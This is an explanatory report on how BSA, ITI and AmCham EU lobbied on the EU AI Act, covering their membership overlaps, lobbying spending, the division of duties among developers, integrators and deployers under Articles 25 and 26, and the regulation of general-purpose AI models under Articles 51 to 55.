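# The positions of BSA | The Software Alliance and ITI on the EU AI Act

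## The associations and the law they lobbied on

BSA | The Software Alliance, now called the Business Software Alliance, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) are trade associations for technology companies. Both are based in Washington, D.C., and have an office in Brussels, where they lobbied the European Union (EU) on its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI in the EU. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in June 2026.

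Over those years, industry and legislators argued about who in the supply chain should have which duties, whether the law should regulate general-purpose AI as such, and which uses should count as high-risk and from what date. The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) also took part. Its members include manufacturers, banks and delivery companies as well as technology firms, so its requests help distinguish what American business in general wanted from what technology suppliers wanted.

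### Three associations with overlapping members

BSA represents makers of enterprise software, meaning software for businesses and other organisations. It used the name "BSA | The Software Alliance" for more than a decade, and most of its papers on the AI Act carry that name. In January 2025 it announced a return to its original name, which its board had approved a few months earlier (BSA, 2025).

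In 2021 BSA's members were mostly established software companies such as Adobe, Oracle and Salesforce. OpenAI joined later, before the association changed its name, and BSA listed Cohere, another developer of language models, among its other recent members. By 2025 BSA represented both specialist developers of general-purpose models and companies that build products on them, two groups that do not always agree on how legal duties should be divided.

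ITI is older than BSA and covers more of the industry, including hardware. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of technology associations, dates ITI's founding to 1916 and lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members. ITI opened its Brussels office in October 2017 and also has staff in India, China, Brazil and South Korea.

AmCham EU is based in Brussels, at the address on its *Summary Note* (2024), and says it speaks for American companies "committed to Europe". It had over 160 members in 2023. According to its *Join us* page, these include law firms and public affairs consultancies as well as large US companies. Much of its work is unrelated to technology, and in 2021 its committee chairs came from companies such as UPS (customs) and Amway (consumer affairs). Its Digital Economy Committee handles digital policy, and the committee's leadership overlaps with BSA's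 membership. AmCham EU's *Annual report 2021* (2022) names Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM as chair, and in November 2026 the chair was Marco Moragón of Workday. Both companies were on BSA's member list in 2021.

Other large companies belong to more than one of the three. AmCham EU's *Annual report 2023* (2024) lists Intel and Microsoft among the companies in leadership posts, and AmCham EU's *Continuing to be the BestinBrussels*, an item about a 2024 lobbying award, names Microsoft, Amazon and Google as members. The table gives the year of the evidence for each membership.

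| Company | BSA | ITI | AmCham EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2021 | 2026 | 2023 |
| IBM | 2021 | | 2021 |
| Microsoft | 2021 | | 2024 |
| Workday | 2021 | | 2026 |
| Amazon | | 2026 | 2021 |
| Google | | 2026 | 2024 |

Intel appears in all three columns. An empty cell does not mean that a company was not a member, since the ITI column includes only four names from a much longer list, and the dates differ. The table therefore gives a minimum for the overlap. Even that minimum means that three associations making the same request are not three independent voices, since Intel could have backed the request through each of them.

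### Staff and money

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their costs and staff in the EU Transparency Register. ITI declared lobbying costs of €600,000 to €699,999 for the year from December 2022 to November 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *ITI* profile, which reproduces the register entry as it stood in February 2024. ITI declared 12 lobbyists, four full-time and eight quarter-time, which is equivalent to six full-time staff. It also paid the Brussels consultancy Acumen Public Affairs between €25,000 and €49,999.

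BSA and AmCham EU have their own entries in the register, under the numbers 75039383277-48 and 5265780509-97. The German parliament's lobby register (German Bundestag, 2022) lists BSA with €130,001 to €140,000 of spending and 1.5 full-time equivalents for October 2024 to September 2025, but that covers lobbying in Germany. *Informations sur American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union*, an entry in the Belgian company database Companyweb, gives AmCham EU's total staff in the 2024 accounts as 28.6 full-time equivalents, whether or not they lobby. Because these figures measure different things, they don't support a ranking of the three by spending.

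Some of the associations' own members declare far more lobbying spending than ITI has. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the campaign group LobbyControl, collected the declarations of the 173 companies and associations that report €1 million or more a year. Amazon declared €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Amazon's figure is more than ten times what ITI had declared a few years earlier. Direct contacts follow a similar pattern. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* counted 101 meetings between AmCham EU and members of the European Parliament since Donald Trump's return to office, against 458 for Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together. The associations are one channel among several for these companies, and probably not the largest.

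Organisations report their own figures to the register, so all the figures need some caution. LobbyControl considers the register full of inaccurate data. It suspects some large lobby groups of declaring too little, and found at least 16 entries with spending that looked implausibly high.

### How the Act classifies AI

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It permits high-risk systems under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, so a chatbot's users, for example, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves the remaining systems, the great majority, largely unregulated.

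Most of the lobbying concerned the high-risk level because it carries heavy duties, including managing risks, checking data quality, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under existing product law, when the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product already needs an outside safety assessment, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring that may prevent someone from getting a loan. The product route deals chiefly with physical safety, while much of Annex III deals with fundamental rights such as equal treatment.

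A company's duties depend on its role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer*, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, uses the system in its work. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties, and deployers have fewer. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider states for it.

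Suppose one company trains a large language model, a second builds it into a tool for ranking job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the second company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is the deployer. BSA would call the first company a developer and the second an integrator, but neither term is a legal category in the Act. Now suppose the second company sells only a general tool for analysing text, and the employer decides on its own to rank applicants with it. Recruitment is then no longer part of the tool's intended purpose, although the applicants face the same risk. Much of the dispute about duties concerned cases of this kind.

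A further set of rules covers the company that trained the model. *General-purpose AI* (GPAI) is AI that can serve many different tasks. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for it, but the final Act places duties on providers of GPAI models regardless of how the models are used. Providers must, among other things, document the model and give information to the companies that build on it. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", have additional duties.

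### From proposal to amendment

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sent it to the two bodies that jointly pass most EU laws: the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a paper from German industry, dates the Council's position to the end of 2022 and Parliament's to June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, Parliament and Council adopted the law in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

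The AI Act's duties were to apply in stages. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for GPAI models that August. In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties applied, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a law to delay and amend parts of the Act. The EU adopted it in June 2026. The Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding a ninth ban, effective December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

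The industry papers were written at different stages of this process, so each addresses a different draft. BSA sent its recommendations in 2021, in response to the proposal. AmCham EU's updated position paper, *AI Act* (2022), is dated 27 November, shortly before the Council settled its position. A joint industry statement followed on 29 September 2023, in the middle of the trilogue. When BSA wrote about "users" in 2021, it meant the parties now called deployers, and a request from that year about general-purpose AI concerned a draft that had no chapter on the subject.

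ITI's contacts with the Commission also cluster around these dates. For February 2021, two months before the proposal, LobbyFacts lists three meetings with AI on the agenda: one with Vice-President Věra Jourová, and one each with staff of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. It lists three more between the proposal and February 2024, in October 2022, November 2023 and January 2024. Only the October 2022 entry names the AI Act. The list omits meetings with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting, and its entries give the subjects discussed but not what ITI asked for.

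### What counts as evidence of a position

An association's own paper is the best guide to its public position. BSA's 2021 submission goes through the proposal article by article and suggests changes, so readers can compare it with the final text. It does not show which members pushed for which point, or which points BSA would have given up to win others. Press releases follow events more quickly and usually contain less legal detail.

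The usable evidence for ITI is narrower and consists mainly of joint statements, though ITI may also have written its own paper on the Act. *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer, 2023) sets out at length the views of ITI's executive vice-president on AI regulation, but he gave it at a US Senate hearing in September 2023, and testimony to American legislators is weak evidence of what ITI asked for in Brussels.

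A signature on a joint statement shows that an association could accept the text, but not who drafted it or how much each signatory cared about it. The wording also tends to reveal less about each signatory as the coalition widens. BSA, ITI and four other associations signed DOT Europe's *AI Act* statement, which opposed late additions on copyright. AmCham EU did not sign, which may mean that it disagreed, was not asked or preferred to write alone. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reports a joint paper that urged Parliament to stay close to the Commission's proposal. BSA signed the paper alongside ACEA, which represents carmakers, and EuroCommerce, which represents retailers. Carmakers and retailers often buy AI that BSA's members sell, so the three associations could agree on that general request and still differ over who should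 be responsible for a faulty system. DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (September 2023) was likewise made on behalf of developers, deployers and users of AI.

Influence is harder still to establish. LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory argue that the Commission's package of November 2025, which included the AI Omnibus, closely mirrors what large technology companies and their associations had demanded. They add that 114 of the 138 participants in five preparatory workshops were companies, and only nine were civil society organisations. The attendance figures are good evidence of unequal access, but the similarity to industry demands is weaker evidence of influence, because others wanted similar changes. As LobbyControl itself notes, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had already singled out the AI Act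 for deregulation in September 2024. LobbyControl also cites the demands of DOT Europe and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), not those of BSA or ITI. In January 2026, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomed the proposal but asked for further changes. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Information Technology Industry Council did not respond* reports that ITI did not reply to the Centre's invitation to comment on the campaigners' analysis, but this is not evidence for or against the analysis.

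The order of events sometimes suggests that an idea in the Act did not come from industry. In September 2020, AmCham EU called for risk-based rules in its position paper *Artificial intelligence*, and the Act takes that approach. But the Commission had already proposed it in a White Paper seven months earlier. BSA quoted the same White Paper in 2021 to support its central request, that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. Where the law follows that principle, the Commission may have kept to its own idea. A convincing case for influence would need more than a match, such as an amendment that repeats an association's wording and appears in the drafts only after the association had sent it.

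## Who should bear the duties: developers, integrators and deployers

The 2021 proposal, like the final Act, placed most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider. Engler and Renda explained in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, that the provider was in essence the last company to develop a system or build it into a product before someone sold or used it. The provider had to check the system against the Act's requirements before it went on sale, a process called a conformity assessment. The user only had to follow the instructions, keep records and watch for serious malfunctions.

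This division suits a company that sells a finished system to a customer who doesn't modify it. Engler and Renda described seven common arrangements, and in several they could not say confidently who would count as the provider. The question mattered to BSA because its members sell software that customers configure, retrain and build on.

### BSA's argument in 2021

In August 2021 BSA made the White Paper's "best placed" principle more precise. It said each obligation, and any liability attached to it, should go to the company best able to identify the risk of harm and reduce it efficiently. Legal scholars call such a company the "cheapest cost avoider", a term Engler and Renda trace to Guido Calabresi's 1970 work.

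BSA also argued that the developer of a general-purpose tool will not know whether a particular customer's use counts as high-risk, but that the customer, who chose the use, will know. The developer may build the tool before it knows who will buy it, and customers may adapt it to many purposes. BSA added that in sales between businesses, suppliers often build AI to the customer's specifications, so the customer also shares in the design decisions.

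BSA concluded that whoever puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use should become the provider, with all the provider's duties. It did not want the tool's developer, or companies that supply components, pre-trained models, data or network services, to count as providers. BSA also wanted deployers of finished high-risk systems to do more of the risk management than the proposal required.

The word "both" causes difficulty because a company that can detect a risk may not be able to act on it. Engler and Renda treat the two as separate questions. An employer might notice that a tool ranks women below equally qualified men but be unable to correct the model. BSA's paper does not settle such cases, and it contains other tests that complicate them. One assigns the greatest responsibility to the company that determines the purposes and means by which a model is "trained and/or used". When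 one company trains the model and another uses it, that test points to both companies.

### The gap in Article 28

Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user, importer or distributor became the provider of a system already on the market if it sold the system under its own name, changed the intended purpose or modified the system substantially. BSA objected that the article did not clearly cover general-purpose AI. If a customer bought a tool with no high-risk purpose and used it to screen job applicants, the text did not clearly make the customer the provider. A year later, Engler and Renda described much the same problem as a small loophole that they thought the Commission had not intended.

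BSA feared that the duties would then fall on the developer. It read the proposal as requiring developers either to meet every high-risk requirement, whatever their tool was for, or to bar customers by contract from using it in the areas the Act covered. BSA was also unsure whether a developer could become liable for high-risk duties retroactively, once a customer had built the tool into a high-risk product.

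Engler and Renda read the proposal differently from BSA. They reasoned that a model without an intended purpose could not be a high-risk system, so developers of general-purpose models would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the Act's oversight. If they were right, BSA was largely asking legislators to make explicit what the proposal already did. Explicit wording would still have helped BSA's members, because a court might have read the proposal as BSA did.

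BSA's remedy was to add a category to Article 28. Users and other third parties would become providers if they used, trained or modified a general-purpose system in a way that made it high-risk. This would cover further training of an existing system and products built through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. BSA thought that Recital 60 of the proposal already implied this, but recitals only explain a law, so BSA wanted the rule in the articles.

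Legislators soon addressed the issue. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed that anyone who gave an existing system a new, high-risk purpose should become its provider. The French presidency then proposed deleting Article 28 altogether, but Parliament's draft report of April 2022 again proposed closing the loophole. BSA may have had some effect, but the timing fits equally well with several careful readers finding the same drafting flaw.

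### AmCham EU on ability and contracts

Section 5 of AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022) addresses a slightly different question, which is how an already identified provider and user should divide the work. AmCham EU wanted each obligation to fall on whichever of them is able to meet it at the point in the system's life when it applies. It said providers should give clear instructions on using the system and managing its data. Users should follow those instructions, take primary responsibility for using the system as intended and share responsibility for monitoring it. AmCham EU's reason was close to BSA's: a company that sells to other businesses may not be able to see how its customers run the system.

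AmCham EU also came close to BSA's position on general-purpose AI, writing that whoever determines the intended purpose should bear the provider's duties. But BSA wanted to amend the Commission's text to achieve this, whereas AmCham EU wanted Parliament and the Council to return to the Commission's text on general-purpose AI.

AmCham EU and BSA also differed on contracts. AmCham EU wanted providers and users to be able to allocate obligations by contract. BSA did not ask for this in 2021, and it mentioned contractual limits on customers only as one of the two unattractive options that the proposal left to developers. Freedom of contract favours the side with more bargaining power. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) warned that smaller companies often cannot negotiate their own terms with large suppliers,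 as the market for cloud services already shows. AmCham EU's members include large buyers of AI as well as sellers, but a large bank is in a much better position to negotiate than a small employer.

ITI is hard to place in this comparison because it has no known paper of its own on developer and deployer roles under the Act. A joint industry statement of 29 September 2023, published by the German digital-economy association BVDW (2023), shows what a wider coalition requested, but it is not evidence of ITI's own view. The statement called for a "fair balance of responsibilities" and for companies along the supply chain to share relevant information. It also asked legislators to let developers of general-purpose systems forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do.

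### What deployers cannot inspect or fix

Critics of the associations' case, which depends on what developers cannot see, point out that there are also things deployers cannot see or change. The company that trained a model chose its data and design, while a customer who reaches the model through an API can only send inputs and receive outputs. In 2022 Engler and Renda thought such a customer would struggle to use many of the usual methods of examining a model, including red teaming (deliberately trying to make it fail). Suppliers also charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing. Engler and Renda concluded that meeting the high-risk requirements through an API would be very difficult and at times "functionally impossible".

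Brown applied the objection to recruitment, using the example of a software developer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on its own data) and sells the resulting service to employers. Brown would require the model's developer to test for bias, because only that company has the access needed to find bias in the model itself. The recruitment software developer would have similar duties for its own changes. Testing the model itself is arguably also more efficient, because a flaw in a widely used model can reappear in every product built on it.

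Brown's analysis also weakens BSA's claim about what developers know, because a developer that offers its model through an API can prohibit some uses and monitor what customers do. BSA's claim is more convincing for software that runs on a customer's own computers than for the cloud services that many of its members sell. Even with a cloud service, though, a developer may see a customer's request without learning what the customer decided based on the answer.

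The developer need not bear every duty. Brown cites an open letter of October 2022 in which European civil society groups argued that shifting obligations entirely to downstream companies would make AI systems less safe. The same groups accepted that companies deploying a system are best placed to handle human oversight, logging and testing for the particular use.

The associations reply that they want to divide responsibility, not remove it from developers. BSA wrote in 2021 that each company in the chain should have clear responsibilities, and AmCham EU would oblige providers to give proper instructions. These proposals do more to inform deployers than to get faulty models fixed. A deployer who learns that a model is biased still needs the developer to correct it, and BSA's 2021 paper proposed no specific duty on the developer to help.

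### Articles 25 and 26 of the final Act

Article 25 of the final Act corresponds to the old Article 28. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended in 2026. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. This is very close to the category BSA requested, but the trigger is narrower. BSA would have included anyone who "uses, trains or modifies" a general-purpose system with that result, while the Act requires a change of intended purpose. For example, a seller that advertises a general tool for ranking job applicants has arguably set that purpose itself, so a customer who uses the tool that way has not changed its intended purpose.

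Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role for the system in question but obliges it to cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. Since the 2026 amendments, the paragraph has listed three forms of help:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
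- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These duties answer much of the critics' objection and go well beyond anything in BSA's 2021 paper. But they do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the joint statement's request to let developers forbid high-risk uses. A clear sentence in the terms of sale may be enough for a supplier to avoid the duties, and a customer who ignores it becomes the provider and has no right to help under Article 25(2). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, raises the opposite concern, that suppliers outside the high-risk category may end up having to support their customers' compliance. CERRE wants the EU to clarify how far that obligation extends.

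The Act gives contracts a smaller role than AmCham EU wanted. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The agreement does not change the provider's legal duties. Only Article 25(1)(a), which covers a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, expressly allows for contracts that allocate the obligations differently. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could help small buyers with the bargaining problem that Brown described.

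According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. For Annex III uses, they must also tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

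BSA and AmCham EU had asked, in general terms, for deployers to do more. But the duties to provide competent oversight and inform the people affected were already in Parliament's draft report of April 2022, and Engler and Renda also supported them. None of these rules applies to recruitment tools yet, because the European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

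### A recruitment product under each text

The table applies each text to the earlier recruitment example, with a bank as the employer. A model company supplies the model, and a software firm builds it into the product the bank uses to rank applicants. In the last row, the bank instead repurposes a general text-analysis tool.

| Company | 2021 proposal | BSA's request | AmCham EU's request | Final Act |
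|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Probably no high-risk duties | Expressly not a provider | No duties for a tool without a particular purpose | Duties for the model, plus a written agreement with the software firm |
| Software firm | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Bank using the product as sold | User with few duties | Deployer with more of the risk management | User responsible for proper use and sharing in monitoring | Deployer under Article 26 |
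| Bank repurposing a general tool | Unclear | Provider | Provider | Provider under Article 25(1)(c) |

The software firm is the provider under every version, because it built the product for recruitment. The texts differ more on what happens when something goes wrong. If the product ranks older applicants too low because of the underlying model, the software firm must fix this but needs the model company's help. Under the 2021 proposal, it could have cited little more than Recital 60 to get that help. BSA's request would have added nothing specific, and AmCham EU's section 5 covered providers and users but not their suppliers. Under the final Act, the software firm can rely on the written agreement, though its usefulness will depend on the terms the firm negotiated.

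The bank must tell applicants about the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the software firm and the authorities and stop using the system. Article 26 also treats financial institutions as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law. The wording does not limit this rule to lending, so it seems to cover the bank's recruitment too, even though financial regulation does not usually deal with job applicants.

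If the bank repurposes a general tool, it takes on all the provider duties for software whose inner workings it may be unable to examine. This is fair in the sense that the bank alone chose the use. But the bank's ability to carry out those duties depends on the seller, which must help only if it has not ruled out high-risk uses.

### Integrators as a third role

The software firm in this example does not fit well into BSA's original division between developers and deployers, because it did not train the model and does not decide whom to hire. In *Unpacking the AI Stack* (April 2025), BSA called such companies integrators and asked the EU to tailor obligations to them.

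The immediate question was when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on the separate duties that the final Act gives providers. BSA wanted a threshold high enough to exclude routine fine-tuning. It also wanted the threshold to be qualitative, arguing that the computing power or money spent on a change does not correspond to its risk. Companies that build a modified model into their own software without selling the model separately would be exempt. Under BSA's proposal, integrators would still tell the next company in the chain about their changes, manage data responsibly and maintain cybersecurity.

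In 2021 BSA argued that further training could make a customer the provider, but in 2025 it argued that most further training should not. The two requests are compatible because the first concerned providers of high-risk systems and the second concerned providers of models. They also protect different members, since the first would spare companies that develop general tools from high-risk duties, and the second would spare companies that build on models from the duties of model providers.

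BSA described the three roles more fully in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026). Developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed but usually know little about the original training or the later use. Deployers know how they use the tool and often deal directly with consumers, but typically cannot see how the developer trained it. Legal scholars make similar distinctions, and Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) goes further by separating companies that fine-tune models from those that only integrate them.

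BSA's definitions of the roles do not always match the Act's. In BSA's example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans is a deployer whether it bought the system or developed it internally. Engler and Renda would treat a company that builds a system for its own use as both provider and user, which means far heavier duties if the system is high-risk. BSA does accept that one organisation can be both developer and deployer.

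BSA also compares its roles to those in privacy law, where a controller decides how and why to process personal data and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a model developer usually makes its main design choices before it has any customer to instruct it. Brown also notes that AI suppliers that call themselves processors may be controllers when they use customers' data to improve their own products.

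The same argument about roles came up again in the debate over Article 50, which sets out the Act's transparency rules. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is a machine and mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, certain AI-generated publications and the use of emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) ran from 8 May to 3 June.

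On the closing day, BSA (2026) said the draft created uncertainty for suppliers whose business customers deploy and customise their platforms. It asked for a clearer division of responsibilities, particularly for configurable systems and for agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. It argued that transparency duties should fall on whoever is best positioned to control how a system is deployed and presented to users. In its submission, BSA also sought exemptions for some business-to-business and professional uses. A month later, a coalition of associations expressed "significant concerns" about the draft in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026).

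If a bank puts a supplier's chatbot on its careers page, Article 50 makes the supplier responsible for making sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, even though the bank designs the page. The supplier could build in a notice that the bank cannot remove, but that would take away some of the flexibility that business customers pay for. Guidelines can explain what the supplier must do in such a case, but they cannot transfer its legal duty to the bank.

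## Whether to regulate general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI (GPAI). In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council drafted three articles on it. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the articles covered systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and applied some of the high-risk requirements to them. Developers would have had to document their systems, meet the same standards as providers of more specialised AI and pass information to the companies building on them. The New Statesman traced this last idea to Google. It also quoted Lilian Edwards, who wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the Act, calling the plan "a big improvement" on the Council's previous draft but "not perfect".

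### The requests of 2022

On 27 September 2022, BSA led nine other associations in asking the EU institutions to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI in the Act (BSA, 2022). They argued that including it would abandon the principle of regulating by risk, burden low-risk AI with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", harm open-source development and slow AI adoption in Europe. BSA's announcement does not name the other nine associations, so it is evidence only of BSA's position.

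The complaint that the French draft imposed impossible obligations was reasonable. The draft covered general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use, which describes almost all of them. A developer that did not rule out such uses could have had to manage the risks of its system being used for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking without knowing whether any customer planned to do so.

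The open-source complaint also had support outside industry. A commentary from the US think tank Brookings (2022) called the Council's plan to regulate open-source GPAI "unusual, and harmful", because it would create legal liability for the models and so undermine their development. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download, so they usually have no contract with users and no way to track what users do. BSA's announcement includes no figures to support the claim about uptake and innovation.

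AmCham EU reached the same conclusion two months later, asking Parliament and the Council in section 2 of its November 2022 paper to return to the Commission's original text. It argued that general-purpose tools and APIs become AI systems only when users give them a purpose. On that view, a general-purpose model falls outside the law altogether, not just outside the high-risk category. AmCham EU also objected to similar provisions in Parliament, where the legal affairs committee had already adopted a report with duties for general-purpose AI providers.

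OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. That popularity also made a return to the 2021 text much less likely.

### Risks from uses and risks from models

Throughout, the associations mainly argued that the Act regulates uses, and a general-purpose model has no single use. One company might use a model to draft marketing emails while another uses it to rank job applicants. Only the ranking threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but a duty on the model adds to the cost of both products. The associations called their preferred approach "technology-neutral", meaning that the law should regulate what a system does, regardless of the technique behind it.

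France, Germany and Italy made the same argument in a joint paper in November 2023, during the trilogue. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* quotes their view that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were concerned about their own industries. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined the French model developer Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company.

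Critics replied that some risks arise in the model itself. In a 2023 policy brief, described in AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, a group of AI researchers argued that these risks can spread to a wide range of products and that the companies building those products cannot effectively reduce them. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, 57 individuals and institutions signed in support.

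The researchers' claim is too strong for some risks. A company selling a recruitment tool can test its rankings, filter the model's answers and have a person check the results, but it depends on the developer to correct the model.

Other harms involve no high-risk product. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* gave the example of people using general-purpose systems to generate disinformation. Someone who does this as a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer under the Act. A law that applied only to listed high-risk uses would place no duty on that person and would not require the developer to make such misuse harder.

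*General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) largely shared the associations' premise that these models have no intended purpose, but treated this as a problem with the Act's design, which it compared to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". Mozilla (2022) argued that the law could not place the key duties only on the original provider or only on the company that adapts a model for a high-risk use, because each controls part of the risk.

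ITI's own advice to companies also doesn't fit well with a purely use-based approach. Its AI Accountability Framework, as MeriTalk reported, includes testing the most advanced models for vulnerabilities before release, when no customer has yet chosen a use for them. ITI presented the framework as a description of good practice and a guide for policymakers, so it doesn't show that ITI wanted the EU to require such testing.

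The argument that AI should be regulated according to its use is a convincing objection to giving model developers the full set of high-risk duties, many of which make sense only for a known use. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to document and test a model, since they can do both without knowing who will buy it.

### Narrower requests in 2023

By the time the trilogue began, the Council of the EU and Parliament both wanted some rules for general-purpose AI. A 2023 Council note compares their texts. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk systems. Parliament's Article 28b set requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products.

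In the statement of 29 September 2023, DOT Europe and 14 other associations, including BSA, ITI and AmCham EU, no longer asked for GPAI to be left out. They instead asked legislators to focus on GPAI and foundation models "if used for high-risk applications". CCIA Europe, which led the statement, said that the rules should cover only high-risk applications of these systems and not the underlying technology. The concession was small, because the associations accepted rules on GPAI only where the Act would have applied anyway.

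Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council preferred a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Bareis (2023), the negotiations stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models.

BSA, ITI and four other associations, but not AmCham EU, signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) on 27 November, while this dispute was still open. The signatories objected to model labels such as "high impact" and "highly capable" because they saw no clear link between the criteria and the risk of the systems companies would build with the models. If legislators insisted on a technical measurement, they wanted it based on scientific consensus and consultation with industry, academics and civil society.

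The same associations asked for a formal mechanism for foundation-model providers to share information about capabilities and limitations with deployers. This request is hard to reconcile with a strict use-based approach. Although the associations wanted the information for high-risk uses, the model's provider would have to collect it, often before knowing whether any customer planned such a use. In practice, BSA and ITI had accepted that the Act should give model providers at least one role of their own.

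The associations also opposed new duties on copyrighted training data. EU copyright law already allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, which includes collecting material to train AI, unless the rightsholder opts out. The associations considered this sufficient and said that legislators were adding copyright rules late, without an impact assessment. That criticism of the procedure was fair, but it did not address how hard it is for rightsholders to check whether a developer has respected their opt-outs if the developer keeps its training data secret.

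### Articles 51 to 55

The negotiators reached a deal less than two weeks later. They kept separate rules for models and the tiered approach, but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains. The term covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems.

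Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI models in the AI Act* (2024) justifies regulating the models themselves on the grounds that many other systems are built on them. Providers need to understand their models well so that other companies can build on them and meet their own obligations.

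Articles 51, 52 and 55 cover models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much data, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, even if the same customers used both versions for the same purposes.

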